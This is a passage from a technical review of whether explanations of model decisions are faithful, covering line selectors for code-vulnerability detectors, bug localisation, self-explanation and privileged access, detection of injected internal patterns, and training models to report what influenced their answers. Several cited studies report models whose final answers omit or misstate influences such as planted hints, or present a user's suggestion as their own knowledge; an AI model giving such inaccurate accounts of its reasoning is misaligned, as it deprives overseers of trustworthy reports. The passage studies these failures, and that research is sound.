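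Fine-tuned language models have a similar weakness. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* trained five models to detect flaws. Without training on written reasoning, the models scored well when the safe examples were unrelated functions but wrongly flagged many patched functions. Training on written reasoning reduced these false alarms, but the models then missed more real flaws.

If a detector still flags a function after a repair, the repaired lines were not necessary for its label. In `full_name`, the detector might give these scores:

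| Edit | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Delete the comment on line 2 | 0.30 |
| Change line 3 to reserve room for both names | 0.84 |
| Replace line 5 with a neutral statement | 0.83 |

A selector that outputs "3, 5" identifies the lines that contain the flaw, but not the line the detector relies on. Deleting the comment is an unusually clean test of that reliance because the code still compiles and behaves as before.

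### How would a perfect flaw-finder do?

Cheng and colleagues' data let us estimate how well a selector that always found the flaw would do in a deletion test. For three detectors, they masked the lines labelled as flawed and measured how far the score fell. The table compares this with the fall from masking the parts that the most effective attribution method chose. These parts are graph nodes for Reveal and IVDetect, which represent code as a graph, and tokens for TokenLSTM.

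| Detector | Triggering lines masked | Fixing lines masked | One attributed part masked | Seven attributed parts masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| IVDetect | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| TokenLSTM | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

A selector that always named the triggering lines would have a comprehensiveness of at most 0.14. One that named the fixing lines would do better, particularly for TokenLSTM, but masking a single well-chosen token would still lower TokenLSTM's score more. The comparison is rough because the selections differ in size and some of the large drops in score may be caused by the mask itself. The detectors are also small and older, and were tested on artificial functions, so the figures may not apply to current detectors.

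The low scores for triggering lines are not necessarily a fault in the detectors, because a patch often leaves the triggering line unchanged. In `full_name`, for example, line 5 is the same before and after the repair. A line that appears in both versions is of little use to a detector trained to tell vulnerable functions from patched ones. A person explaining the flaw would probably still mention line 5.

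The same answer can become more or less faithful when the detector changes. Cheng and colleagues retrained the three detectors on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions that differed mainly in the fixing lines. The fall caused by masking those lines grew from 0.53 to 0.59 for TokenLSTM and from 0.21 to 0.30 for IVDetect, but shrank from 0.18 to 0.15 for Reveal. A selector that named the fixing lines would have been slightly more faithful to two of the detectors after retraining, even with no new information about them.

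### Giving the language model the classifier's line scores

A language model can also receive a classifier's line scores as evidence. *DCE-LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this to find dead code, which is code that never runs or whose result the program never uses. In one example, a programmer accidentally put quotation marks around the variable name `s3`, so the program stored the text "s3" and never used the variable.

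A small CodeBERT classifier first labels the whole program "normal", "unused" or "unreachable". If the label is not "normal", the system computes each line's leave-one-out influence on the classifier's probability for each type of dead code, and sets negative values to zero. If a line contains a condition, such as `if` or `while`, the system masks the condition instead of deleting the line, because deleting it would change which code runs and could create new dead code.

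Leave-one-out suits this task better than it suits vulnerability detection. Deleting an unused line removes the problem, so the classifier's probability should fall. Deleting a line that the program needs can leave an earlier variable unused, which should raise the probability. But the method still has difficulty with redundancy, such as two unreachable blocks in the same program. Chen and colleagues report that their system sometimes misses dead lines when several occur together, as we would expect from this weakness.

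The lines with scores close to the highest then go to a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter language model, which decides whether they are dead, explains why and writes a corrected program. The table shows F1 out of 100 for the complete system and for versions with one part removed.

| Version | Unused code | Unreachable code |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 94.0 | 96.7 |
| Without line scores | 90.3 | 93.5 |
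| Without the classifier | 64.7 | 91.3 |
| Without the language model | 93.5 | 96.6 |

The line scores added about three to four points, so the language model made some use of them. Most of the system's accuracy came from the classifier, which did almost as well alone but could not explain or repair anything. These figures measure whether the system assigned the right type of dead code to each program, not whether the language model's explanations match what the classifier depended on. The language model does, however, start with a list of lines based on the classifier's measured sensitivity.

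### How well do language models locate flaws?

If a classifier depends on the flaw, a language model could find the influential lines by finding the flaw. Prompted models have often been poor at finding flaws too. The usual measure is Top-1 accuracy, the share of functions for which the first line a model names is one of the labelled lines.

In *Where's the Bug?*, Stein, Wayne and colleagues (2025) tested several models on eight datasets of bugs in Python, Java and C. The average Top-1 accuracy was 8.7% for random choices, 16.2% for Llama 3.3 70B and 18.1% for GPT-4o. On artificial C programs with security flaws, GPT-4o scored 2.6%, below the 5.8% for random choices.

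The paper's own method, Bug Attention Probe, uses the internal values that a language model computes while processing a function, rather than the model's answer to a prompt. It trains a small extra network, called a probe, to predict from these values whether the function contains a bug. The training data don't include the bugs' line numbers. To locate a bug, the method adds up the probe's attention weights for each line and ranks the lines by the total. With an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, this reached an average of 35.0%, nearly double GPT-4o's figure. The probe had the advantage of training on examples from these datasets, while the prompted models were given none.

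This suggests that a model's internal values can contain more information about a bug's location than its written answers do. It also shows that a classifier's attention can match a flaw's location better than Detection Alignment might suggest. The probe is itself a classifier, but its attention weights don't measure its sensitivity, and the study evaluated them only against the known bugs. On code of 60 lines or more, every method did little better than chance.

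Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal*, tested whether newer open models could find lines labelled as vulnerable, using 2,100 prompts per model. Top-1 accuracy was 9.0% for Gemma 4 31B and 4.1% for Qwen3.6-27B. Allowing five lines raised the share of functions with at least one correct line only to 12.0% and 6.3%. Gemma's Top-1 accuracy was 10.6% when the prompt described an ordinary code review and 8.1% when it used security terms. Gemma reached 29.4% on a different task, finding the root causes of flaws in Java projects.

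These results are not an upper limit for language models. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B are mid-sized models, well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. Answer keys that mark the lines changed by a patch as the flaw also make models look worse than they are. Patches often leave the exploitable statement unchanged, so a model can identify the right statement and still get no credit.

Even a perfect Top-1 score would show only that a language model can locate flaws, not that it knows which lines a classifier is sensitive to. In `full_name`, a model that names line 3 is marked correct because the flaw is there, but changing line 3 lowers the detector's score by only 0.01.

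### Explaining another model's verdict on code

In *Towards Human-interpretable Explanation in Code Clone Detection using LLM-based Post Hoc Explainer*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 directly about the decisions of GraphCodeBERT, a classifier that judges whether two pieces of code are clones. Two programs counted as clones if they solved the same programming competition problem, even if they were written differently. The researchers gave GPT-4 a pair of Java programs with GraphCodeBERT's verdict and confidence, and asked it to explain the verdict and quote the five lines from each program that had contributed most.

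GPT-4's prompt also included four or eight other pairs with GraphCodeBERT's predictions. These gave GPT-4 some evidence about the classifier, which most selectors lack. But the examples were whole programs that differed in many ways, so they could not isolate the effect of a single line.

The researchers generated 200 explanations for ten pairs and checked them automatically. Between 78% and 98% agreed with GraphCodeBERT's verdict, depending on the settings. Since the prompt contained the verdict, this mostly measures whether GPT-4 repeated it correctly. The researchers counted the quoted lines as correct whenever a text search found them in the original programs, which it did in 80% to 93% of cases.

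People then read 20 further explanations and rated 19 of them good, though the raters' agreement on quality was only fair (0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement). They judged some of the quoted lines in 14 of the 20 to be bad examples. Many of these lines were routine statements that set up input, start a loop or print a result. The researchers propose asking instead for lines that express the program's main logic.

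That change would make the explanations more plausible but could make them less faithful. GraphCodeBERT was wrong about six of the ten pairs in this part of the study, and in three of those it labelled unrelated programs as clones. Competition programs often share the same code for reading input and printing "Case #1". This shared code may have misled the classifier, and if so, a prompt that ruled out routine lines would hide the cause of the mistake.

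Neither the automatic nor the human check involved running GraphCodeBERT on altered programs, so the study does not show whether the quoted lines affected its decisions. There is very little direct evidence of this kind for code, because studies have mostly compared selected lines with known flaws or asked people whether the lines looked sensible.

A few changes would make the clone study a direct test. A tester could replace the ten quoted lines with neutral statements and run GraphCodeBERT again, then do the same with ten random lines of similar length and with the ten lines that an attribution method ranks highest. For the three pairs of unrelated programs, they could also rewrite only the shared input and output code. If the prediction changed to "not clones", the routine lines that the raters disliked would have been a correct explanation of the error.

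## Does a model know the causes of its own decisions better than another model does?

GPT-4 explained GraphCodeBERT's verdicts using only the programs, the verdicts and a few example predictions. A language model might explain its own label better, because the same network produces both the label and the explanation. Philosophers call such an advantage *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without observing their own behaviour. A language model has privileged access if it can use information about its own workings that an outside observer cannot.

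A model's correct report about itself doesn't show that it has privileged access to its own workings. After writing a sentence, a language model can identify the *temperature* used, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a follow-up in which a different model read the same prompt and sentence and inferred the temperature just as well, because the style of the sentence revealed it.

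### Comparing a model with an informed outsider

To test whether a model knows the causes of its own decisions better than another model does, researchers choose a target model, record how its outputs respond to different inputs, and give these records to both the target and a second model. Both then predict what the target will do with new inputs. If the target has privileged access to its own workings, its predictions should be more accurate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an influential version by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. That model predicted its behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour.

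A stronger model may predict better no matter whose behaviour it predicts, so a fair test runs in both directions. Suppose model A predicts its own behaviour with 70% accuracy, and model B predicts A's with 75%. On B's behaviour, B scores 85% and A scores 72%. B wins both times, but A trails by only 5 points on its own behaviour and by 13 on B's:

average own-model advantage = ½ × [(70 − 75) + (85 − 72)] = 4 points

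*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a stricter standard from Song and colleagues, under which a self-report must be more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same compute or less. For a 60-line function, a self-report would then be compared only with methods that use no more compute than one reply, which excludes a full deletion test.

### What an outsider can learn from experiments

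A language model with no access to a classifier's internals can explain its decisions well if it is given the results of the right experiments. *In-Context Explainers* (Kroeger, Ley and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain small, separate classifiers, including a single-layer network that labelled product, film and business reviews as positive or negative. For each review, the prompt listed 16 copies with some words missing and the effect on the classifier's output, and GPT-4 named the words that mattered most.

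The researchers then removed those words and measured the change in the classifier's score. In their best example, removing GPT-4's choices changed the score 35% more than removing random words did. The figure for LIME was 30% with the same number of altered copies and about 41% without that limit. On the other two sets of reviews, with the same prompt, removing GPT-4's choices changed the score only about 10% and 14% more than removing random words.

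This approach would suit the logging classifier. If a tester made 16 copies of `save_name` and kept each line with probability ½, about four copies would lack both logging calls and score 0.1, and the rest would score 0.9. GPT-4 or a short program could find the pattern in that list.

Another prompt gave GPT-4 rows from a table of data, each with an attribution method's ranking of its features, and asked it to rank the features of a new row. The prompt included no experiments on the new row. With four examples, GPT-4's rankings were as good as the method's. The task was easy for one of the classifiers, a logistic regression, because the researchers compared the rankings with the classifier's coefficients. These are the same for every input, so GPT-4 could score well by copying an example's ranking.

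### Evidence that models have an advantage

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that a trained copy of Qwen3-8B predicted the original model's decisions much better than a trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B did, on a task close to line selection. They added a line such as "Hint: A", with a random letter, to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They ran the original Qwen3-8B with and without the hint and recorded whether its answer changed, and to what. The answer changed in about half of the examples. They then trained both copies on these records and had them predict the outcome for new questions.

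| Model predicting Qwen3-8B's behaviour | Entire prediction correct | Whether the answer changes (F1) | Content of the answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 87.0 | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 70.5 | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 44.4 | 35.3% |

Whatever access Qwen3-8B has, it made little use of it before training. The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases.

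The trained model may have succeeded by answering the question itself. Suppose the hint is B and Qwen3-8B answers B. Removing the hint changes the answer only if Qwen3-8B would otherwise have chosen another option, such as D. A copy of Qwen3-8B tends to get the same questions right and wrong as the original, so it can find the original's answer without the hint by attempting the question, whereas Llama-3.1-8B has to predict how Qwen3-8B would answer.

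This would still give the model an advantage over an outsider, but the model would be repeating the decision without observing how it was made. Singh and colleagues point out that the test by Binder and colleagues leaves the same ambiguity. To select lines this way, a model would have to imagine the function without a line and judge it again. In the decision-boundary experiments, models had trouble finding the smallest edit that reverses their own label, which suggests that they do this only roughly.

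Li and colleagues also trained models to describe which kinds of text activate a given pattern in the internal values of Llama-3.1-8B, and scored the descriptions out of 100 against reference labels. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, scored 77.0, so the advantage over Qwen3-8B was not limited to Llama-3.1-8B itself.

The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two models' internal values. Singh and colleagues argue that such results follow from the networks' design, because each model learns to work with its own internal values and another model needs a conversion to use them. This explains much of the gap for internal patterns, but it doesn't directly explain the gap for hints, where both models read ordinary text.

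*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that training a model to explain itself also changes its behaviour, so records of its earlier behaviour become outdated. The trained model's explanations matched its new behaviour better than they matched the records it had trained on.

### Do self-explanations tell an observer more?

Mayne and colleagues also tested for privileged access using their *simulatability* score, the net share of an observer's prediction errors that an explanation removes. They replaced each self-explanation with an explanation from another family's model that had given the same answer. The observers came from neither family.

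| Model family | Score with its own explanations | Score with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better for every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, even when the other explainer was stronger. Some of the advantage may come from the reasoning a model wrote before its answer, which only that model could use. But the Gemma 3 models wrote no such reasoning and still had a 1.7-point advantage.

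The advantage of self-explanations is small compared with the benefit of any good explanation. Explanations from another model family scored 88% to 95% as high as self-explanations. If an observer is right 70% of the time without an explanation, even the 4.3-point difference raises its accuracy by only about 1.3 percentage points (0.3 × 4.3).

The comparison also favours the self-explanations, because the other model was explaining its own answer. It was not asked to explain the target and had no records of the target's behaviour. Two models might both predict heart disease for a patient, one mainly because of age and the other because of chest pain. Each model's explanation would then fit its own decision better, even if both had only listed the factors they rate as medically important. Another model that had studied the target's past decisions might have explained them as well as the target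 did.

Self-explanations were also sometimes worse than none. Depending on the model, between about 6% and 15% led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

### Evidence from ordinary conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested for privileged access on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, collects examples in four steps:

1. A target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. It answers each prompt 30 times, or 10 times when the examples are for training.
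2. A stronger model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising that behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, reruns the target after each edit and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep the well-supported cases.

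In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining an animation script that contained this JavaScript function:

```js
1  function randomNum(max, min) {
2      return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
3  }
```

`randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 11, because the random part runs from 0 to 9 and the function then adds 2. In 26 of 30 answers, the model gave the range as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, only 1 of 30 answers contained this mistake. The names `upper` and `lower` also caused the mistake, while `multiplier` and `offset` did not.

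A list of lines can't identify the parameter names as the cause. The names occur on lines 1 and 2, which are almost the whole function, so a model confused by the arithmetic would naturally answer "1, 2" as well. Deleting either line would break the function without testing the effect of the names. Renaming the parameters isolates that effect because the code still does the same thing.

Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the rest. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about themselves and, in separate runs, claims about each other. Every run used 23,944 examples.

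Another model did as well as the model trained on its own behaviour, both on 1,497 new claims about Qwen3-8B and on 1,392 about Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either target and read only the conversation and the claim, did about as well as each of the four trained models, or slightly better.

The main training runs gave a similar result, with the trained models' AUROC within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's on every set of claims from new conversations. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one.

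With planted hints, which model judged better depended on the type of hint. When a user had added an opinion to a moral question, the trained Qwen3-8B had a balanced accuracy of about 0.87 in judging whether the opinion had changed its answer, compared with 0.78 for Opus 4.8. For hints in MMLU questions, Qwen3-8B scored 0.65 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.83. Opus 4.8 probably benefited from its ability to answer the MMLU questions correctly, because Qwen3-8B's answers were more often correct when they didn't depend on the hint.

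Karvonen and colleagues also gave Opus 4.8 tools for reading a target's internal values. For claims about Gemma-3-27B, Opus 4.8's AUROC was 0.814 without the tools and 0.808 to 0.812 with them. One tool describes the internal values in words, but its descriptions stated the causal link for only three of 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour. The information may still be in the network, but these tools did not make it usable.

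Two other papers found little sign of an own-model advantage. One of them, *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), trained models to estimate how likely an edit was to change an answer. Qwen3-8B predicted Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour better than Llama-3.1-8B did, although Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B showed an own-model advantage when paired. Zeng, Assis and Wang conclude that an explainer's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is explaining itself.

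*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' descriptions of their behaviour with what they do. A model's behaviour had a correlation of 0.24 with its own answers about itself, 0.35 with other models' answers about themselves, and 0.28 with its answers about "capable AI agents in general". The models seem to have described how AI systems usually behave, with little that was specific to themselves.

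### Why the results conflict

The three main tests differ in what the outsider knew and what the models had to predict.

| Behaviour tested | Outsider's evidence about the target | Question | Own-model advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hints in MMLU questions | Same training records as the target | Does the answer change without the hint, and to what? | 25 points |
| Decisions about short profiles and moral dilemmas | None beyond having given the same answer | How will the target answer a similar case? | 1.7 to 4.3 points |
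| Unexpected behaviour in conversations | Same training records as the target | Will this edit change how often the behaviour occurs? | None found |

Shared training data can't explain the conflict between the first and third rows, because both outside models shared training data with the target. The two tests also used nearly the same pair of models. The conflict more likely comes from how varied the behaviours were. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that any explainer must first learn how the target generally behaves. With a single kind of hint, this takes few examples, and further training can teach the model to use information it has about itself. With thousands of unrelated behaviours, 23,944 examples may be too few to reach that stage.

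They also suggest that the effect may be fragile. Binder and colleagues found no privileged access with planted hints when they used GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B.

The form of the question may also matter. In the MMLU test, a model had to know what Qwen3-8B would answer without help, and a copy of Qwen3-8B is well placed to know this. The CHIVE claims required only a yes or no answer, and the prompt included the target's response and the usual rate of the behaviour. Another model could therefore read in the prompt much of what only the target might otherwise have known.

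To check this, researchers could repeat the MMLU comparison using only questions that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B answer alike without a hint. If the 25-point gap disappeared, shared knowledge of the subject would explain it. If a large gap remained, Qwen3-8B would probably have more specific information about how it responds to hints.

### Finding a sentence that someone has tampered with

In another group of experiments, researchers change a model's internal values but not the text. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly." They added a pattern associated with an unrelated concept to the model's internal values while it processed one of the sentences, then asked it which sentence contained the "injected thought".

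The model was accurate only when the injection was into one of the network's early layers. At favourable injection strengths, its accuracy peaked at 88% at layer 2, against 10% for guessing, and was 76% at layer 3 and 65% at layer 4. It fell to chance or below from layer 11 onwards.

This result meets the definition of privileged access more clearly than the earlier results do. An outsider who reads only the text can't do better than 10%, because the text is the same wherever the injection is made.

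The choice among ten sentences matters because a yes-or-no question gave a misleading result. When asked whether it had detected an injection, the model reached an adjusted accuracy of 97%. But the same injections increased its "yes" answers just as much when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so they had pushed it towards "yes" in general.

Finding the injected sentence may need little self-knowledge. In the layer just after an injection, all 32 attention heads shifted towards the altered sentence, and later layers gradually turned this into an answer. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) ran a nine-sentence version of the test on OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published copies from many stages of training. They also trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the model's internal values.

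| Stage of OLMo 3 32B | Simple classifier | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The simple classifier was right 37.2% of the time even when the network had random, untrained weights. The injection therefore leaves a trace that is easy to find, and the model mainly has to learn to report it. How well it reports the trace also depends on how the sentences or other positions are labeled. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at locating an injection among ten positions ranged from 27% to 72% across six sets of labels.

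The models may not identify the disturbance as internal. Singh and colleagues compared injections with strange changes to the text itself, and three open models could not reliably distinguish the two. This suggests that the models can detect something unusual but not whether it came from their input or from tampering.

Finding an altered sentence is a different task from finding one that drove a decision. The `TODO` comment in `full_name` may determine the detector's label, but it is ordinary text that produces ordinary internal values, so there is no alteration to detect. A model could also notice an injection into the `return` line that had no effect on the label. The experiments test whether a model can locate a disturbance, but they don't measure whether the disturbance changed a decision.

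A combined experiment could test both abilities. Researchers could ask a model to classify a function, inject a pattern into one line at a time, and record which injections change the label. After each injection, they would ask the model whether the disturbance had changed the label. A model that only detects disturbances would answer "yes" every time, which would give it a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Scoring well above that would require some information about what the disturbance did.

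## Can training make models report influence accurately?

Training can make a language model much better at reporting whether a piece of added information changed its answer. The gains are smaller for questions without added information, and none of the studies below trained a model to choose among the lines of a program. Most of this research builds on experiments with misleading hints.

### Planted hints

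In these experiments, researchers add a hint to a question, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". If the model's answer changes to B, they check whether its explanation mentions the professor. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such hints could change language models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues repeated the test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering. These models also often left out the hints, with acknowledgment rates as low as 25%.

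Young compared the reasoning of twelve open-weight models with the answers that users see. In 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that a hint pointed to, a keyword for the hint appeared in the reasoning 88% of the time but in the final answer only 33% of the time. The keyword search is crude, because words such as "source" and "pattern" can appear for other reasons, especially in reasoning thousands of words long. Still, someone who reads only the answers would miss most of the acknowledgments of the hint.

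Asking models to disclose influences is easier than training them to, but it can produce false reports. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave eleven models questions with misleading hints, and they mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised this to 100%, but the models also seemed to report a hint in 68.2% of trials that contained none. That figure is probably too high, because the detection program counted any reply with words such as "hint" or "notice", which would include "I notice no hints". Even a correct report that a hint is present doesn't show whether the hint affected the answer.

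### Correcting the model's last line

Zhou and colleagues train models to report what their answers depend on. Without such training, most of the eleven frontier models rarely named a suggestion that had influenced their answer, and GPT-5 mini named suggestions almost regardless of whether they had influenced its answer. The eleven models' balanced accuracies ranged from 0.50 to 0.66.

Their training method, CREDIT, has four steps:

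1. The model receives a question with a piece of information, such as a user's suggestion. It reasons, answers and adds a line that begins "RELIED ON".
2. The researchers sample four answers to the question without the suggestion and apply their four-answer rule, under which the suggestion is influential if the original answer follows it but the new ones rarely do.
3. A program replaces only the last line. If the suggestion was influential, the new line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise, the new line says "none".
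4. The researchers fine-tune the model to produce its own reasoning and answer with the corrected last line.

The labels don't require human annotators, but each model needs its own set of labels because a suggestion that sways one model may not sway another. The training data covered users' suggestions, retrieved passages, software tool output and answers from another AI system. The training set for Qwen3-8B had 27,498 examples.

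The table shows the results for users' suggestions before and after training. An omission means the model failed to name an influential suggestion, and a false attribution means it named one that made no difference.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Omissions | False attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
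| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

On the larger set of questions that the frontier models had answered, the trained models scored between 0.79 and 0.81, well above GPT-5.5's 0.66.

Practice at writing the last line can't explain the gain. Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the same examples with the correct last lines shuffled among them. That model still named suggestions in about a fifth of cases, but equally often whether or not they were influential, so it scored 0.50.

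Training the reasoning didn't make the final answers more accurate either. In another version, the researchers added a sentence to the reasoning that acknowledged the suggestion whenever it was influential. Qwen3-8B learned to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but apparently still left it out of its final answers, which stayed at 0.50. The training examples kept the model's original last line, usually "none", which might have caused this. But when the researchers excluded that line from training, the scores were almost the same, at 0.73 and 0.50.

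### Agreeing with a suggestion and depending on it

The useful part of the model's report is whether it would have given the same answer without the user's suggestion, because the user can already see whether the answer agrees with the suggestion. Among answers that agreed, training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy at reporting this from 0.49 to 0.77, and from 0.51 to 0.80 on a new set of 500 questions. The trained model could therefore distinguish answers that depended on the suggestion from those that only agreed with it, but not reliably.

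Most of the trained Qwen3-8B's false attributions came from confusing agreement with influence. Across six kinds of information, it made 142 false attributions, and 139 were for answers that agreed with the information. For example, a user suggested that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses. The model answered 32 every time without the suggestion, but after training it stated that it would not have given this answer without the user. These errors were more common when the model's answers without the information were less consistent. The false attribution rate was 16% when all four of those answers agreed with the information and 40% when only three did.

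The trained model also made 197 omissions. In one, a user suggested that the actor Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in the television series "Dallas". The model answered "J.R. Ewing" and reported that it had relied on nothing, although it correctly answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times without the suggestion. Annotators reviewed 50 omissions and found that the model had presented the borrowed answer as its own knowledge in 32.

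In code too, a selector could pick lines that agree with the label instead of lines the classifier depends on. For example, the unchecked copy in `save_name` is a good reason for the label "vulnerable", but the logging classifier doesn't depend on it.

### Why training on suggestions made other reports worse

Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on users' suggestions alone. Its balanced accuracy rose to 0.82 on suggestions but fell from 0.72 to 0.53 on tool outputs. The last line of every training example either named the user's suggestion or was "none". The model therefore learned to write "none" when a tool had supplied the answer, and did so in 63 of the 75 validation cases where the tool's output was influential.

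Training on all four kinds of information raised the score for tool outputs to 0.84. It also improved reports about some kinds absent from training. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 for a tag that marked an answer as verified, and from 0.68 to 0.79 for a user who claimed to be an expert. With different wording, these gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08.

Training barely improved the model's reports about notes in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. In one test, a neutral note in the system prompt gave a wrong answer to the question. The trained model then answered correctly only 1% of the time, so it almost always followed the note. Yet it named such notes in only 2% of the cases where they were influential. If the model had a general ability to detect what its answers depend on, it should have reported such a strong influence, unless it had some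 separate tendency not to mention its system prompt.

### Rewarding accurate explanations

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of the effect of a single inserted word. Suppose a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and decides that Jordan wanted to help. If inserting "secretly" makes the model decide that Jordan wanted to take credit instead, a faithful explanation should mention that word.

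They first fine-tuned models to say whether the inserted word had changed the decision. The correlation between the models' answers and the actual changes rose from −0.01 to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen3-8B. But when the trained models had to explain their decisions, they often wrote that the word had no effect. As in CREDIT's reasoning experiment, an ability learned in one format didn't carry over to another.

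Reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward, worked better. An explanation earned a reward if it mentioned an influential word or left out a non-influential one. The correlation between whether a word was mentioned and whether it was influential reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. With equal numbers of influential and non-influential words, a correlation of 0.54 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of at most 0.77.

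Some of the gain may come from changes in the models' decisions. Cheah and colleagues measured influence once, before training, and kept using those labels as the models changed. A model's score could therefore have improved because its decisions came to fit the old labels better. The researchers did not measure how much the decisions shifted.

Training Llama on inserted words helped only slightly with hints about a user's opinion, where it reached a correlation of 0.18. Training it on hints did not help with inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

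### From hints to ordinary questions

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model for reasoning that lets a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. When the original question contains a planted hint, the changed question leaves it out. If the second model predicts wrongly, the first rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence, and the researchers train it on a rewrite that leads to a correct prediction.

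In one case, a woman asked whether she had been wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and the user added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion in its reasoning and answered "no", but did not report that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it first argued for "yes" and then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view.

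On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model detected 87% of influential hints after training, up from 12% before, with a false alarm rate below 3%. The method also improved reports on hints that were absent from training.

Hase and Potts then trained separate models on ordinary changes, such as asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture, or replacing "most" with "least". The second model's predictions improved by only about two percentage points. On two of the four datasets, this gain came from the trained model's answers becoming easier to predict without the reasoning. They also found that training on hints didn't help with ordinary changes, and training on ordinary changes didn't help with hints. This matters for line selection because a normal function doesn't contain an obvious added hint.

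Training also helped little with evidence *against* an answer, such as a fake code comment marking one option as incorrect. Each model's score was the geometric mean of the share of influential hints it detected and the share of non-influential hints it correctly left out. Training raised Qwen3-235B's score from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. A bounds check is evidence against the label "vulnerable", so a selector trained on lines that support a label may miss the safeguards that lowered a classifier's score.

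### Training on the most influential word

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* comes closer to line selection, because its models choose from all the words in a text. The researchers measured each word's leave-one-out influence by replacing it with a redaction mark. They treated the most influential word as the correct answer and used it to build three kinds of training example. One named the word, another redacted it, and the third replaced it with a word intended to reverse the label.

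They trained two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 50,000 examples for each task and style. The table shows how often carrying out the larger model's explanation changed its label, before and after training.

| Task | Naming a word | Redacting a word | Changing a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short posts | 14.0% → 25.5% | 11.0% → 20.4% | 30.3% → 59.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 17.7% → 29.9% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 24.3% → 19.2% |
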